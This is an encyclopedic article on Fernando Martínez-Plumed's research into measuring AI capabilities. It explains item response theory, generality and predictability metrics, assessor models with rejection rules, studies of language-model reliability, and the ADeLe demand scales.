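# Fernando Martínez-Plumed on measuring AI capabilities and AI progress

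## His career and his case for measuring AI systems item by item

Fernando Martínez-Plumed is a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV) in Spain who studies how to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Developers usually test a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or problems with a scoring rule, and report the result as one average. The average is useful for ranking systems, but much less useful for predicting whether a system will succeed on the next problem, or on a kind of problem that the benchmark barely covers.

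Martínez-Plumed studies how AI systems perform on individual questions or problems, which test designers call items, rather than their average scores. From successes and failures across many items, he and his co-authors estimate how hard each item is and how able each system is. Nearly all of this is joint work, most often with José Hernández-Orallo, a colleague at Valencia. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), on which Martínez-Plumed is third author, took the approach further.

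He earned all his degrees in Valencia. UPV's *Fernando Martínez Plumed* profile lists a bachelor's in computer science (2009), a master's in software engineering and formal methods (2010), a diploma in engineering business management (2011) and a doctorate (2016). He then worked at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, where he wrote reports on AI progress. He is now an associate professor at UPV and sits on the Expert Group on AI Futures of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Fernando Martínez-Plumed* profile credits him with a key role in developing and reviewing the EU's AI Act.

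His doctorate, on incremental general-purpose learning, was about building a learning system called gErl. It is an example of inductive programming, in which a computer writes programs from examples of what they should do. The user defines the operations that turn one candidate rule into another, and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) chooses among them. A related 2015 paper dealt with how a learner that keeps gathering rules has to consolidate some and forget others. The *Publications* page on his website shows his turn to measurement in 2016, when he and Hernández-Orallo, with three co-authors, surveyed the computer models that researchers had built since the 1960s to solve intelligence tests. Some of these programs scored well on one type of problem, such as continuing a number series, and could do little else. Psychologists use intelligence tests because a person's score tends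 to go along with success at many other mental tasks, but a specialised program's score doesn't indicate this wider ability.

His data science work includes a 2020 re-examination of CRISP-DM, the standard description of the steps in a data-mining project, and methods for automating data wrangling, the cleaning and reshaping of raw data. He has also worked on using only a black-box model's behaviour to identify which family of machine learning methods produced it. Two further joint papers came out of the evaluation community's workshops and discussions. *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (2017) covers new test platforms, and *Mapping Intelligence* (2018) discusses what an atlas of human, animal and machine intelligence would require.

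### Performance and capability

The problem with the intelligence-test programs is a general one. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) distinguished task-oriented evaluation from ability-oriented evaluation. The first measures how well a system does the job its designers built it for. The second measures what a system can do or learn to do, including on problems that are new to it. Most AI research used only task-oriented evaluation, which works well for a chess program or a Mars rover but poorly for a general-purpose system.

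This rests on the difference between performance and capability. Performance is a system's score on a given set of items, so it changes when the items change. Capability is a property of the system and stays the same whichever items are used. Compared with an item's difficulty, it explains and predicts whether the system succeeds.

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023), a policy article in *Science* with Martínez-Plumed among its sixteen authors, illustrates this with a system that labelled faces as male or female. Its accuracy was 90%, but a breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. If the system were tested only on light-skinned faces, its accuracy would rise sharply, although the system itself would be the same.

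Averaging also hides decisions about what matters. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks for language models, has a leaderboard that combines them into an overall score, and in a simple average a task about sports counts as much as one about causal reasoning. A system can also get a high average for the wrong reasons. One image classifier scored highly at telling ships from horses but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source. In breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had caught. Those misses matter more than the average to a hospital choosing between replacing its radiologists and adding an AI system to work alongside them.

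Other researchers can find such things only if they can see the result on each item, and mostly they could not. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. That figure should not be used to describe current practice, since it predates public releases such as HELM, a language-model benchmark whose makers published the results for every item. Burnell and colleagues mainly ask researchers to publish every system's recorded result on every item, together with the item's label and any annotated features. They also want researchers to break down results by features that may affect performance, explain how they averaged the results, and build benchmarks that deliberately vary the important features, because a large scraped dataset split at random is not guaranteed to cover them.

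Reporting results item by item takes work, because someone has to annotate the items. Analysts who split the results into small groups may also find patterns that are due to chance, so they need large and varied item sets, corrections for multiple comparisons and, where possible, features chosen in advance. Some researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first from their data. According to the article, results are still worth releasing without annotations, because others can add them later. The method on which Martínez-Plumed built his early reputation needs no annotations, only a table of successes and failures.

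### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing. It estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together, from the same table of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a system succeeds on an item is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

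Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the system has a 50% chance of success. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability around that level.

If items have discrimination a = 2, a system with ability θ = 1 has a 0.88 probability of success on an item of difficulty 0 and a 0.12 probability on an item of difficulty 2. If the discrimination were 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.62 and 0.38, so one answer would give far less information about a system's ability.

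At first, θ, a and b are all unknown. A standard procedure starts with rough abilities, such as the number of correct answers, and fits the item parameters to them. It then holds the item parameters fixed, re-estimates the abilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change. A system gets a high ability estimate by solving items that separate strong systems from weak ones, so two systems with the same number of correct answers can have different estimated abilities.

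In 2016 Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues applied this to classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*. The paper won the best paper award at that year's European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They treated each example in a dataset as an item and 128 classifiers from 15 families of methods as the students. The researchers added seven artificial classifiers as reference points, including one that is always right, one that is always wrong and three that guess at random. They used a version of the model with a third parameter to account for lucky guesses.

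Their clearest result concerns items with negative discrimination, on which weak classifiers succeed more often than strong ones. The team tested the method on an artificial dataset of 200 points in three classes, after deliberately corrupting 10% of the points. The model gave negative discrimination to exactly the 20 corrupted points and positive discrimination to the other 180. One corrupted point had a difficulty of about −1 and a discrimination of about −1.6. With those values, the formula gives a weak classifier with ability −2 about an 83% chance of matching the recorded label, and a stronger one with ability 1 about a 4% chance. The stronger classifier has learned the real pattern, so it is marked wrong where the label is incorrect.

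On real data the diagnosis is less certain. In a set of 270 heart-disease records, with no noise added, negative values mostly occurred where a record of one class sat among records of the other. Such a record could be mislabelled or could describe an unusual patient, and the statistics don't show which. The authors therefore favour dropping these items when comparing classifiers, but are more doubtful about dropping them from training data.

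Surprisingly, many classifiers had higher estimated abilities than the perfect classifier. Under the model, more able systems are more likely to fail items with negative discrimination, so getting all of those items right lowered the perfect classifier's estimate. Once the team removed them, the perfect classifier ranked first and the always-wrong one last. The guessing parameter was also hard to interpret. It should be about 0.25 in a school exam with four options, but for classifiers it had no connection to the number of classes, and the team concluded that it only gives the curve more freedom to fit the data.

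They also plotted each classifier's success rate against item difficulty, calling the result a classifier characteristic curve. On the heart data, a neural network had the best overall accuracy of the nine methods compared, at 97% against 96% for a random forest (a method that pools many decision trees). On the hardest group of items, the forest scored 83% and the network 81%. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar known examples, led on the easy and medium items but was second-worst on the hard ones. These gaps rest on a few dozen records, so the shape of the curves is more informative than the exact ranking. *Item response theory in AI* (Martínez-Plumed, Prudencio and colleagues, 2019) is the full journal account of the approach and covers how IRT parameters relate to other measures of how hard an example is.

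### Generality and the game benchmarks

IRT describes an item with two numbers, difficulty and discrimination, but a system with only one, ability. In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) added a fourth indicator, generality, which measures how consistently a system solves the easier items before it fails on the harder ones. They call the two pairs dual indicators, and used the term in the title of the journal version, *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2020). Generality is the steepness of a system's curve as difficulty rises, just as discrimination is the steepness of an item's curve as ability rises.

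They explain the idea with an ordinary pocket calculator, which counts as general for multiplication even though it fails on numbers too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not count as general, however long its display was.

A system's generality is 1 divided by the sum of the variances of its results within each level of item difficulty. For example, two systems might each solve 6 of 10 items, with two items at each of five levels. System A fails only the four hardest items, while System B fails four at random.

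| Difficulty level | A solves | B solves | Variance for A | Variance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 (hardest) | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

B's variances add up to 1, so its generality is 1. A's add up to 0, so its generality is infinite, the maximum. The two systems have the same average score and the same plain variance over all ten items, 0.24, so neither of those measures can distinguish them. Generality alone does not measure strength. A system that solved only the two easiest items would also have infinite generality, which is why the authors report it alongside ability.

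They tried the four indicators on two sets of video games. The first was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, for which they gathered published results of about 40 learning methods on 49 games. The second was the 2015 General Video Game AI competition, in which 23 programs played 49 games that the programs' designers had not seen, for a total of 28,175 trials. Success meant reaching human level on an Atari game, or winning at least as often as losing in the competition.

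Eight Atari games dropped out because either every method failed (as on *Montezuma*) or every method succeeded (as on *Krull*), so their results could not distinguish between the methods. Of the 41 left, 37 had positive discrimination. *Tennis* had the highest difficulty and slightly negative discrimination, probably because a player who never serves avoids heavy losses, so this crude strategy can beat one that tries to win points but has not yet learned how. In the competition, 148 of the 154 items analysed had positive discrimination.

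Ability and generality were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.16 on Atari and −0.03 in the competition. The authors took this as reassurance that progress on the two benchmarks had not come mainly from specialising. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only enough Atari games for about four difficulty levels, and because the authors used the slope of each system's curve at the halfway point as a stand-in for generality in this comparison.

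*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), with Martínez-Plumed as fourth author, extended the idea to humans and other animals. Its measures of capability and generality do not depend on the other test-takers. The main result was again that an individual can be very specialised but highly capable, or general but low in capability.

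### When the pool changes

The main objection to IRT in AI is that its estimates depend on which other systems took the test. If only 2 of 20 systems solve an item, its estimated difficulty is high. If 20 newer systems are then added and all solve the item, its estimated difficulty falls. The estimated abilities of the first two systems may fall too, although their answers haven't changed. Adding or removing items can also move the estimates. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo concede this in their paper. Slides from a 2024 tutorial, *Item Response Theory for NLP*, describe this circularity as critical in AI, especially in adversarial testing, where test-makers select items because existing systems fail on them.

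Part of the shift is harmless. An IRT scale has no natural zero or unit, so a new pool of systems may simply move or stretch it, much as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius, and a set of shared items is enough to convert between the old and new scales. The shift does harm when it changes the order of the items by difficulty. If a new type of system easily solves items that every earlier system failed, and struggles with items they solved, no conversion will help, and one difficulty value per item describes neither group well.

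The problem is worse when few systems are tested. An AI benchmark may have thousands of items but only a few dozen systems, whereas large exams have thousands of test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI data often depart from the conditions of human testing. In the video game competition, which had 23 programs, the estimated difficulties ran from −29.58 to 84.53, on a scale where abilities normally lie within a few units of zero. The software's fit checks rejected none of the models, but a difficulty of 84 mostly means that the data were too sparse to place the item.

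Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest some repairs. Competition organisers can estimate the item parameters once, publish them and reuse them for later entrants, re-estimating only when the population has changed a lot. Researchers can anchor the scale with systems whose strength they control, such as a random forest with more or fewer trees. The more thorough cure is to derive difficulty from the task itself, and this is the route that led the group to scales that need no pool of systems. (It would also help with brand-new items, whose difficulty IRT cannot estimate until some systems have attempted them.)

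Other researchers keep finding uses for the pool-based models. The 2016 paper left the analysis of whole datasets for later, and Pereira, de Queiroz and colleagues (2025), again including Prudêncio, took it up in *Novel Applications of Item Response Theory for Analysing Data Set Complexity*. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) treated each benchmark much as IRT treats an item, with its own difficulty and slope, to put many benchmarks and AI models on a single scale. Benchmarks now go out of date so quickly that an old model and a new one may have no test in common, but they can be compared through intermediate models that took some of the old tests and some of the new. Ho and colleagues used the scale to estimate, among other things, that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

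This does not refute the objection, since the joint scale also depends on the models and benchmarks used to build it. That dependence does limited harm when the scale is used to follow a trend across those same models and benchmarks. It is a bigger drawback for someone deciding whether to give a system a particular job, because a system's position on the scale does not show which tasks it can do.

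## Predicting which questions a model will get wrong

Anyone who relies on an AI system needs some idea of when it will fail. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lexin Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and thirteen co-authors proposed a research field for studying how to anticipate this. They define predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate an AI system's "validity indicators", measurable outcomes such as whether an answer is correct or an output is safe. This is less demanding than predicting the output itself. For example, a marketing team may want a speech that surprises them but still want to know beforehand that it will contain nothing offensive.

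Their example is six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average success rate of 62.5%. The first car's success depends on how winding the road is and the second's on fog, so a passenger in either car can decide whether to set off by checking one condition. The success of two more depends on both. No simple rule based on road and fog can capture when the last two fail, so the authors consider them worse cars.

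In the simplest case, the unpredictability of a system is

Q = min E[(p − v)²]

Here v is 1 if the system succeeds on an item and 0 if it fails, and p is the predicted probability of success. The average squared error is the Brier score, and a perfect score is 0. The minimum covers all the predictors that someone has the resources to build, so a model with ten clues may be able to predict a system that a passenger with one clue cannot. Even the best predictor can leave some error. If success is pure chance with probability 0.7, the best forecast is always 0.7, and its Brier score is 0.21.

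Martínez-Plumed and his colleagues want predictability to take priority over performance. A general-purpose system has no single specification to verify it against, and nobody expects it to work on every input, so users need to know where it works. A human supervisor can overrule a system in time only if they can tell when it is likely to go wrong. Liability for damage often depends on whether someone could have foreseen the damage.

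The strongest objection to putting predictability first is that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. The authors raise this themselves and propose looking for the best trade-off between accuracy and predictability, which is a weaker claim but easier to defend. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with navigation tasks, an entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much harder to predict. Which is preferable depends on how much harm an unexpected failure would do.

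### Assessors and rejection rules

One possible way to predict a model's errors is to use the confidence that many models can attach to their answers. But the model has to run first, and training on human feedback has made language models' confidence less accurate. Answering well and estimating confidence well can also conflict. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) gives an example in which researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for both. On questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, its confidence estimates generally improved throughout training, while its accuracy peaked early and then declined.

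Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed a separate model, the assessor, which learns from test results that developers would otherwise just average. It works like this:

1. Run the system on many items and record whether it succeeds on each.
2. Describe each item by features that are available before the system runs, such as its length or topic. If the data cover several systems, add features of the systems, such as their size.
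3. Train a second model to estimate the probability of success from these features, and check it on items it has not seen.
4. Give each new item to the assessor first. If the estimated probability is too low, reject the item or send it to a person or another system.

The proposal, published in a conference track for speculative ideas, was that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. In the Animal-AI results, predicting from the overall success rate of all entrants gave a Brier score of 0.248, and using each entrant's own success rate improved it to 0.176. A model that also used the features of each task scored 0.148. With only three of those features (the reward's size, distance and position on one axis), the score was 0.154.

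A similar method can estimate the difficulty of a brand-new item, which IRT alone cannot do. In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022) trained standard regression models to predict IRT difficulty in areas ranging from classification to automated reasoning. The estimates help to diagnose failures, because a system that fails on an easy item probably does so for some reason other than the item's difficulty. They still depend on a pool of systems, because the IRT difficulties used for training come from that pool's results. The method also gives only one value per item, while an assessor can give a different probability for each system.

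In *Reject Before You Run* (2022), Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tried assessors on language models. They used a small random forest to assess four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on data-wrangling tasks. Its Brier scores were between 0.125 and 0.144, slightly worse than the 0.096 to 0.122 for the models' own confidence, but it could reject items before GPT-3 ran on them. Rejecting every item with an estimated chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Out of 100 requests, GPT-3 alone would have got about 55 right and 45 wrong. The rule would have blocked about 21 of the wrong answers and one of the right ones, raising accuracy on the rest to 69%.

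The best threshold depends on the penalties for errors and refusals. If a wrong answer has a penalty of W, a refusal has a penalty of R and a correct answer has none, then accepting an item with probability of success p carries an average penalty of (1 − p)W. Accepting is better than refusing when p is above 1 − R/W. The table shows five requests, with the penalty for a refusal set at 1.

| Estimated chance of success | Expected cost if an error costs 10 | Decision | Expected cost if an error costs 2 | Decision |
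|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | accept | 0.02 | accept |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | accept | 0.10 | accept |
| 0.80 | 2.00 | refuse | 0.40 | accept |
| 0.60 | 4.00 | refuse | 0.80 | accept |
| 0.05 | 9.50 | refuse | 1.90 | refuse |

When the penalty for an error is 10, the rule has an expected penalty of 3.6, compared with 16.1 for accepting everything and 5 for refusing everything. When the penalty for an error is 2, the rule's expected penalty is 2.32, compared with 3.22 for accepting everything. By the same formula, a threshold of 1% makes sense only if the penalty for a refusal is almost as large as the penalty for an error. That threshold was reasonable for saving money on hopeless queries, but a hospital would need a much higher one and would lose more correct answers.

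The same arithmetic helps with the dispute over predictability and performance. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and its errors are random, while another is right 60% of the time but has an assessor that predicts every error, so it can refuse those requests. Over 100 requests, the first makes 5 errors and the second makes none but refuses 40 times. The second is better only if an error is more than eight times as bad as a refusal, which is plausible for a drug dose but not for a film recommendation.

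### The *Nature* study of larger language models

Most people who use a language model have no assessor and go by their own sense of what is difficult. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper with Martínez-Plumed as third author, tested whether that works. It covers 32 models released from 2020 to 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" and others were "shaped up", meaning developers had trained them further to follow instructions or give answers people prefer.

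The researchers used five types of task and surveyed people, mostly non-experts, about how hard the items looked. They used the answers to place every item on a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

| Task | Items | Basis of difficulty | Example, with its difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Number of letters | "ngiotuq", for "quoting" (50) |
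| Geography | 2,341 | How little known the city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) |
| Science | 1,544 | Human ratings | What light shining through a diamond can do (37) |
| Transforming text | 730 | Length and amount of change | Extracting the domain from an email address (39) |

They asked the models each question in 15 natural wordings and sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer is a refusal, an evasion or text that does not answer the question.

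Human difficulty was a good guide to success, since the models got fewer items right as difficulty rose. But users still had to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The team measured how well errors matched difficulty with the generality metric from their earlier work. Neither larger size nor further training clearly improved it.

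Shaped-up models gave more correct answers than raw ones, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. It also didn't rise much with difficulty, as it would if models declined the questions they were likely to get wrong. The comparison is a little unfair to the shaped-up models, because much of the raw models' avoidance was stray text rather than caution. Still, users can tell from stray text that something has gone wrong, which they can't tell from a plausible wrong answer.

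Shaped-up models were also less sensitive to wording, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty. A model might fail when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed with "3913 + 92 =". Some wordings worked better on hard items and worse on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording because it solved a hard problem could get more errors on simple ones. *Your Prompt is My Command* (2023), by Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, counts the effort a person spends on prompting as part of a system's generality. By this standard, a model that can do many tasks only after careful rewording is less general than one that does them when asked plainly.

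In a second survey, participants judged whether the models' outputs were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as hard. The only questions on which they rarely did so were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both simple to check. The authors conclude that relying on human oversight of these models is hazardous where accuracy is critical.

"Less reliable" in the title therefore means that the models' errors became harder for people to anticipate or notice, even though their accuracy rose. The authors suggest that this happened because developers rewarded things like benchmark scores and answers that never hedge, and that different training could change it.

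### Replies and later tests

Several outside researchers commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia praised the study but doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or additions, which the models find particularly hard. He also pointed out that the study does not cover o1, an OpenAI model released two weeks earlier and trained to reason at length before answering. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid tried the study's example prompts on o1-preview by hand and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

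Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues responded to the gap with dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest tasks, the o1 models spent from 50 to over 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. These examples show that the failures still occurred, but they don't show how often, because the researchers chose them. Haya Coll's trial, which pointed the other way, has the same weakness.

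Later studies with larger samples find some of the same problems in newer models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires a model to succeed across ten slightly different versions of a prompt. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% under the stricter score, and the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 83% to 40%. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 test of twelve models as tools for medical assessment, found that several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one of three identical runs.

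The most relevant evidence on avoidance comes from *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (October 2026), which reports on twelve current models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all set to high reasoning effort. Skill at the calculations did not go together with rejecting flawed problems. Spotting a flawed problem is a different task from declining one that is too hard, but both require a model not to answer just because someone asked.

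Newer studies also examine size and training. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that larger models begin their responses with better knowledge, but that this knowledge deteriorates more as the response goes on. Many of the errors did not show up in the model's own uncertainty, which supports using an external assessor. The reported models have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes a more direct test of shaping, in which researchers compared models before and after training them to sound warmer. The probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average.

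None of these studies plots errors against human difficulty as the *Nature* study did. They show that models released after 2023 are still inconsistent, but not whether current models have a range of easy questions on which they never fail. Moros-Daval, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, aims to create such a range in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025). In this approach, a model replies "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below a threshold, such as 80%. A threshold should be judged by whether users get either a correct answer or an admission of ignorance on the questions they find easy, and not only by whether average accuracy rises.

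### Scoring a model together with its assessor

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), with Martínez-Plumed as fourth author, introduced a benchmark for the trade-off between performance and predictability. Each entry pairs a language model with an assessor. The assessor may use the question, and even the model's internal activity while processing it, but not the model's answer.

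To score a pair of model and assessor, the benchmark ranks the items by the assessor's estimated probability that the model will succeed, rejects those with the lowest estimates and calculates the model's accuracy on the rest. Repeating this with more and more rejections gives an accuracy-rejection curve. The main score is the share of items a pair can keep while holding the error rate on them below a chosen limit, such as 20%, 10% or 5%. A pair that must reject 80% of the items to meet the limit scores 20%. A model that always fails scores zero, however predictable it is, whereas ranking by predictability alone could place it near the top.

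The team paired each of 41 models with 12 simple assessors, making 492 pairs. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult exam-style questions, and tested them on another part. One of their measures was AUROC, the probability that an assessor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. Most pairs scored close to that, and the best scored near 0.7.

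Several pairs kept a good share of the items at an error limit of 20%, but that limit was not very demanding, because the best model was already right 75% of the time. At 10% the share dropped sharply, and at limits below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. Scores also fell when the team applied the same assessors to BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 5,761 reasoning problems that were not used in training. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo had found the same problem in *100 instances is all you need* (2024). Their method requires less testing, because one assessor covers many models and a new model is tested on only a small reference set, but its predictions also became much worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

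These results do not show that the models are inherently unpredictable, because unpredictability depends on the predictors available. These assessors were basic classifiers that used numerical summaries of the question's text. People may not do much better. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, in which participants only slightly outperformed random guessing at predicting when GPT-4 would be right.

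One way to improve assessors is to change what they learn to predict. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) give the example of a company that uses a model to estimate households' energy use and wants to know in advance how large the squared error will be for each customer. The obvious approach is to train the assessor on squared errors, but the company could instead train it on another measure of error and convert its predictions afterwards. They compared the two approaches on 20 datasets, ten with numerical predictions and ten with classifications.

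The indirect approach often worked better than the direct one. For numerical predictions, the best training target was a logistic error, which levels off for very large mistakes. When the goal was to predict squared error, the indirect approach's wins exceeded its losses by eight across the ten datasets. A likely reason is that the largest errors are mostly noise, and squaring them gives them too much weight in the assessor's training. For classification, the best target was a logarithmic score. Assessors that learned the direction of an error as well as its size were worse at predicting size, so extra information did not help in itself.

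The experiments used decision trees and related methods on tables of data, so the result may not carry over to language models. The authors also judged the assessors by how well they ranked the errors. But a rejection rule that weighs the consequences of errors and rejections also needs accurate probabilities, because its threshold works only if items with an estimated 90% chance of success succeed about 90% of the time.

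The other approach is to give the assessor better information about each question. For *General Scales*, Zhou and colleagues trained assessors on ratings of the abilities each question demands.

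## Scales for what tasks demand and what models can and tend to do

In item response theory, an item's estimated difficulty falls when stronger systems join the pool. The ratings in *General Scales* avoid this because they describe what an item requires, regardless of which systems attempt it. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand at levels from 0 (none) to 5 and above, with three example items per level. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated each item on every rubric. For example, the classic puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

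Eleven of the rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and extend a taxonomy used in earlier studies of work. Five cover areas of knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The other two are atypicality, or how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. An item with ten simple additions, all of which must be right, has a higher volume than an item with one, but needs no more quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance of getting an item wrong by guessing, which is 75% for a question with four options.

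### How the method estimates ability

The researchers run a system on all the rated items and plot its success rate at each level of one demand. Other demands could distort the result, since a system might fail an easy science question because the logic is hard. So at each level, they keep only the items whose other demands are no higher than that level. They fit a logistic curve to the success rates, and the system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with an ability of 4 should solve about half of the level-4 items, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

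Researchers can then compare a system's abilities with an item's demands. In the paper's example, a system has four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds three of the demands but falls two levels short on the second, so researchers would predict that it will fail and attribute the failure to the second ability. The system would be more likely to succeed if that ability were higher or the item demanded less of it.

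Turning such a comparison into a probability is harder. In the published paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula that applies the logistic function to each gap between ability and demand, then averages the results. For the four abilities above, the logistic function gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Their geometric mean is 0.52 and their arithmetic mean 0.67, so neither average predicts the failure that seems obvious from the second ability. The best version of the formula reached an AUROC of 0.757 on the real items, but its probabilities were off by about 0.11 on average. A trained assessor does better because it can learn how much each demand matters.

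Ability is steadier than accuracy when the mix of items changes. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, estimated from 3,785 items, of which it solves 62%. Repeating the 699 items at level 5 another 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%. Its ability would stay at 4.3, because its success rate at level 5 would not change and the curve gives every level with enough items the same weight.

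The choice of items still influences the estimates somewhat. Many items combine several demands, and the researchers acknowledge that their filter makes the estimates depend on which demands tend to occur together in their collection. The estimates do not depend on other systems, however, because the method uses only the results of the system it measures.

### Human and machine ratings

All of this depends on sensible ratings. Five people rated a sample of items, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. They then settled on consensus ratings, and GPT-4o's agreement with those averaged 0.86.

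The panel and GPT-4o sometimes disagreed widely. On a question about the results of fertilisation, the panel chose level 0 for knowledge of applied science and GPT-4o chose level 4. GPT-4o was one of the models being tested, so its weaknesses could have affected its ratings. But the researchers found almost no link between its disagreements with the panel and its failures on the same questions.

The results do not depend on GPT-4o alone. When the team used the Chinese open model DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, its agreement with the panel was 0.83 and the predictions were almost as good. The far smaller Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.74 and gave somewhat worse predictions. But all three raters are language models and the panel has only five members, so a misunderstanding shared by the raters and the panel would not show up as disagreement.

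### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The researchers rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks and called the collection ADeLe, for Annotated Demand Levels. The selection is uneven, with 5,631 items from MMLU-Pro but only 34 from a spatial reasoning task, according to the list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. All the items are text, so the collection does not cover images, robotics or navigation, and few items require a system to act over several steps.

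Many benchmarks did not match their descriptions. Some lacked specificity, meaning they also required abilities they were not supposed to test. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Others lacked sensitivity, because their items covered only a narrow range of levels. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time had this problem, so they could not distinguish well between systems above or below that range.

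The supplement applies the same analysis to the dispute over whether language models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solves nearly all of GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems. On OlymMATH, which contains olympiad-style questions, it solves 61.8% of the easy problems and 13.3% of the hard ones. GSM8K has low reasoning demands, while OlymMATH's easy problems are mostly around level 3 and its hard ones around level 4. The model's ability lies in that range, where its accuracy drops most sharply with each extra level of demand. The finding, as summarised in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), is that AI can reason, "but only to a point".

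A benchmark can be harder without requiring more reasoning. GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of the GPQA expert science questions, requires more knowledge than the full set but slightly less reasoning. A high score on it is therefore better evidence of expert knowledge than of reasoning, although AI companies often present it as evidence of reasoning.

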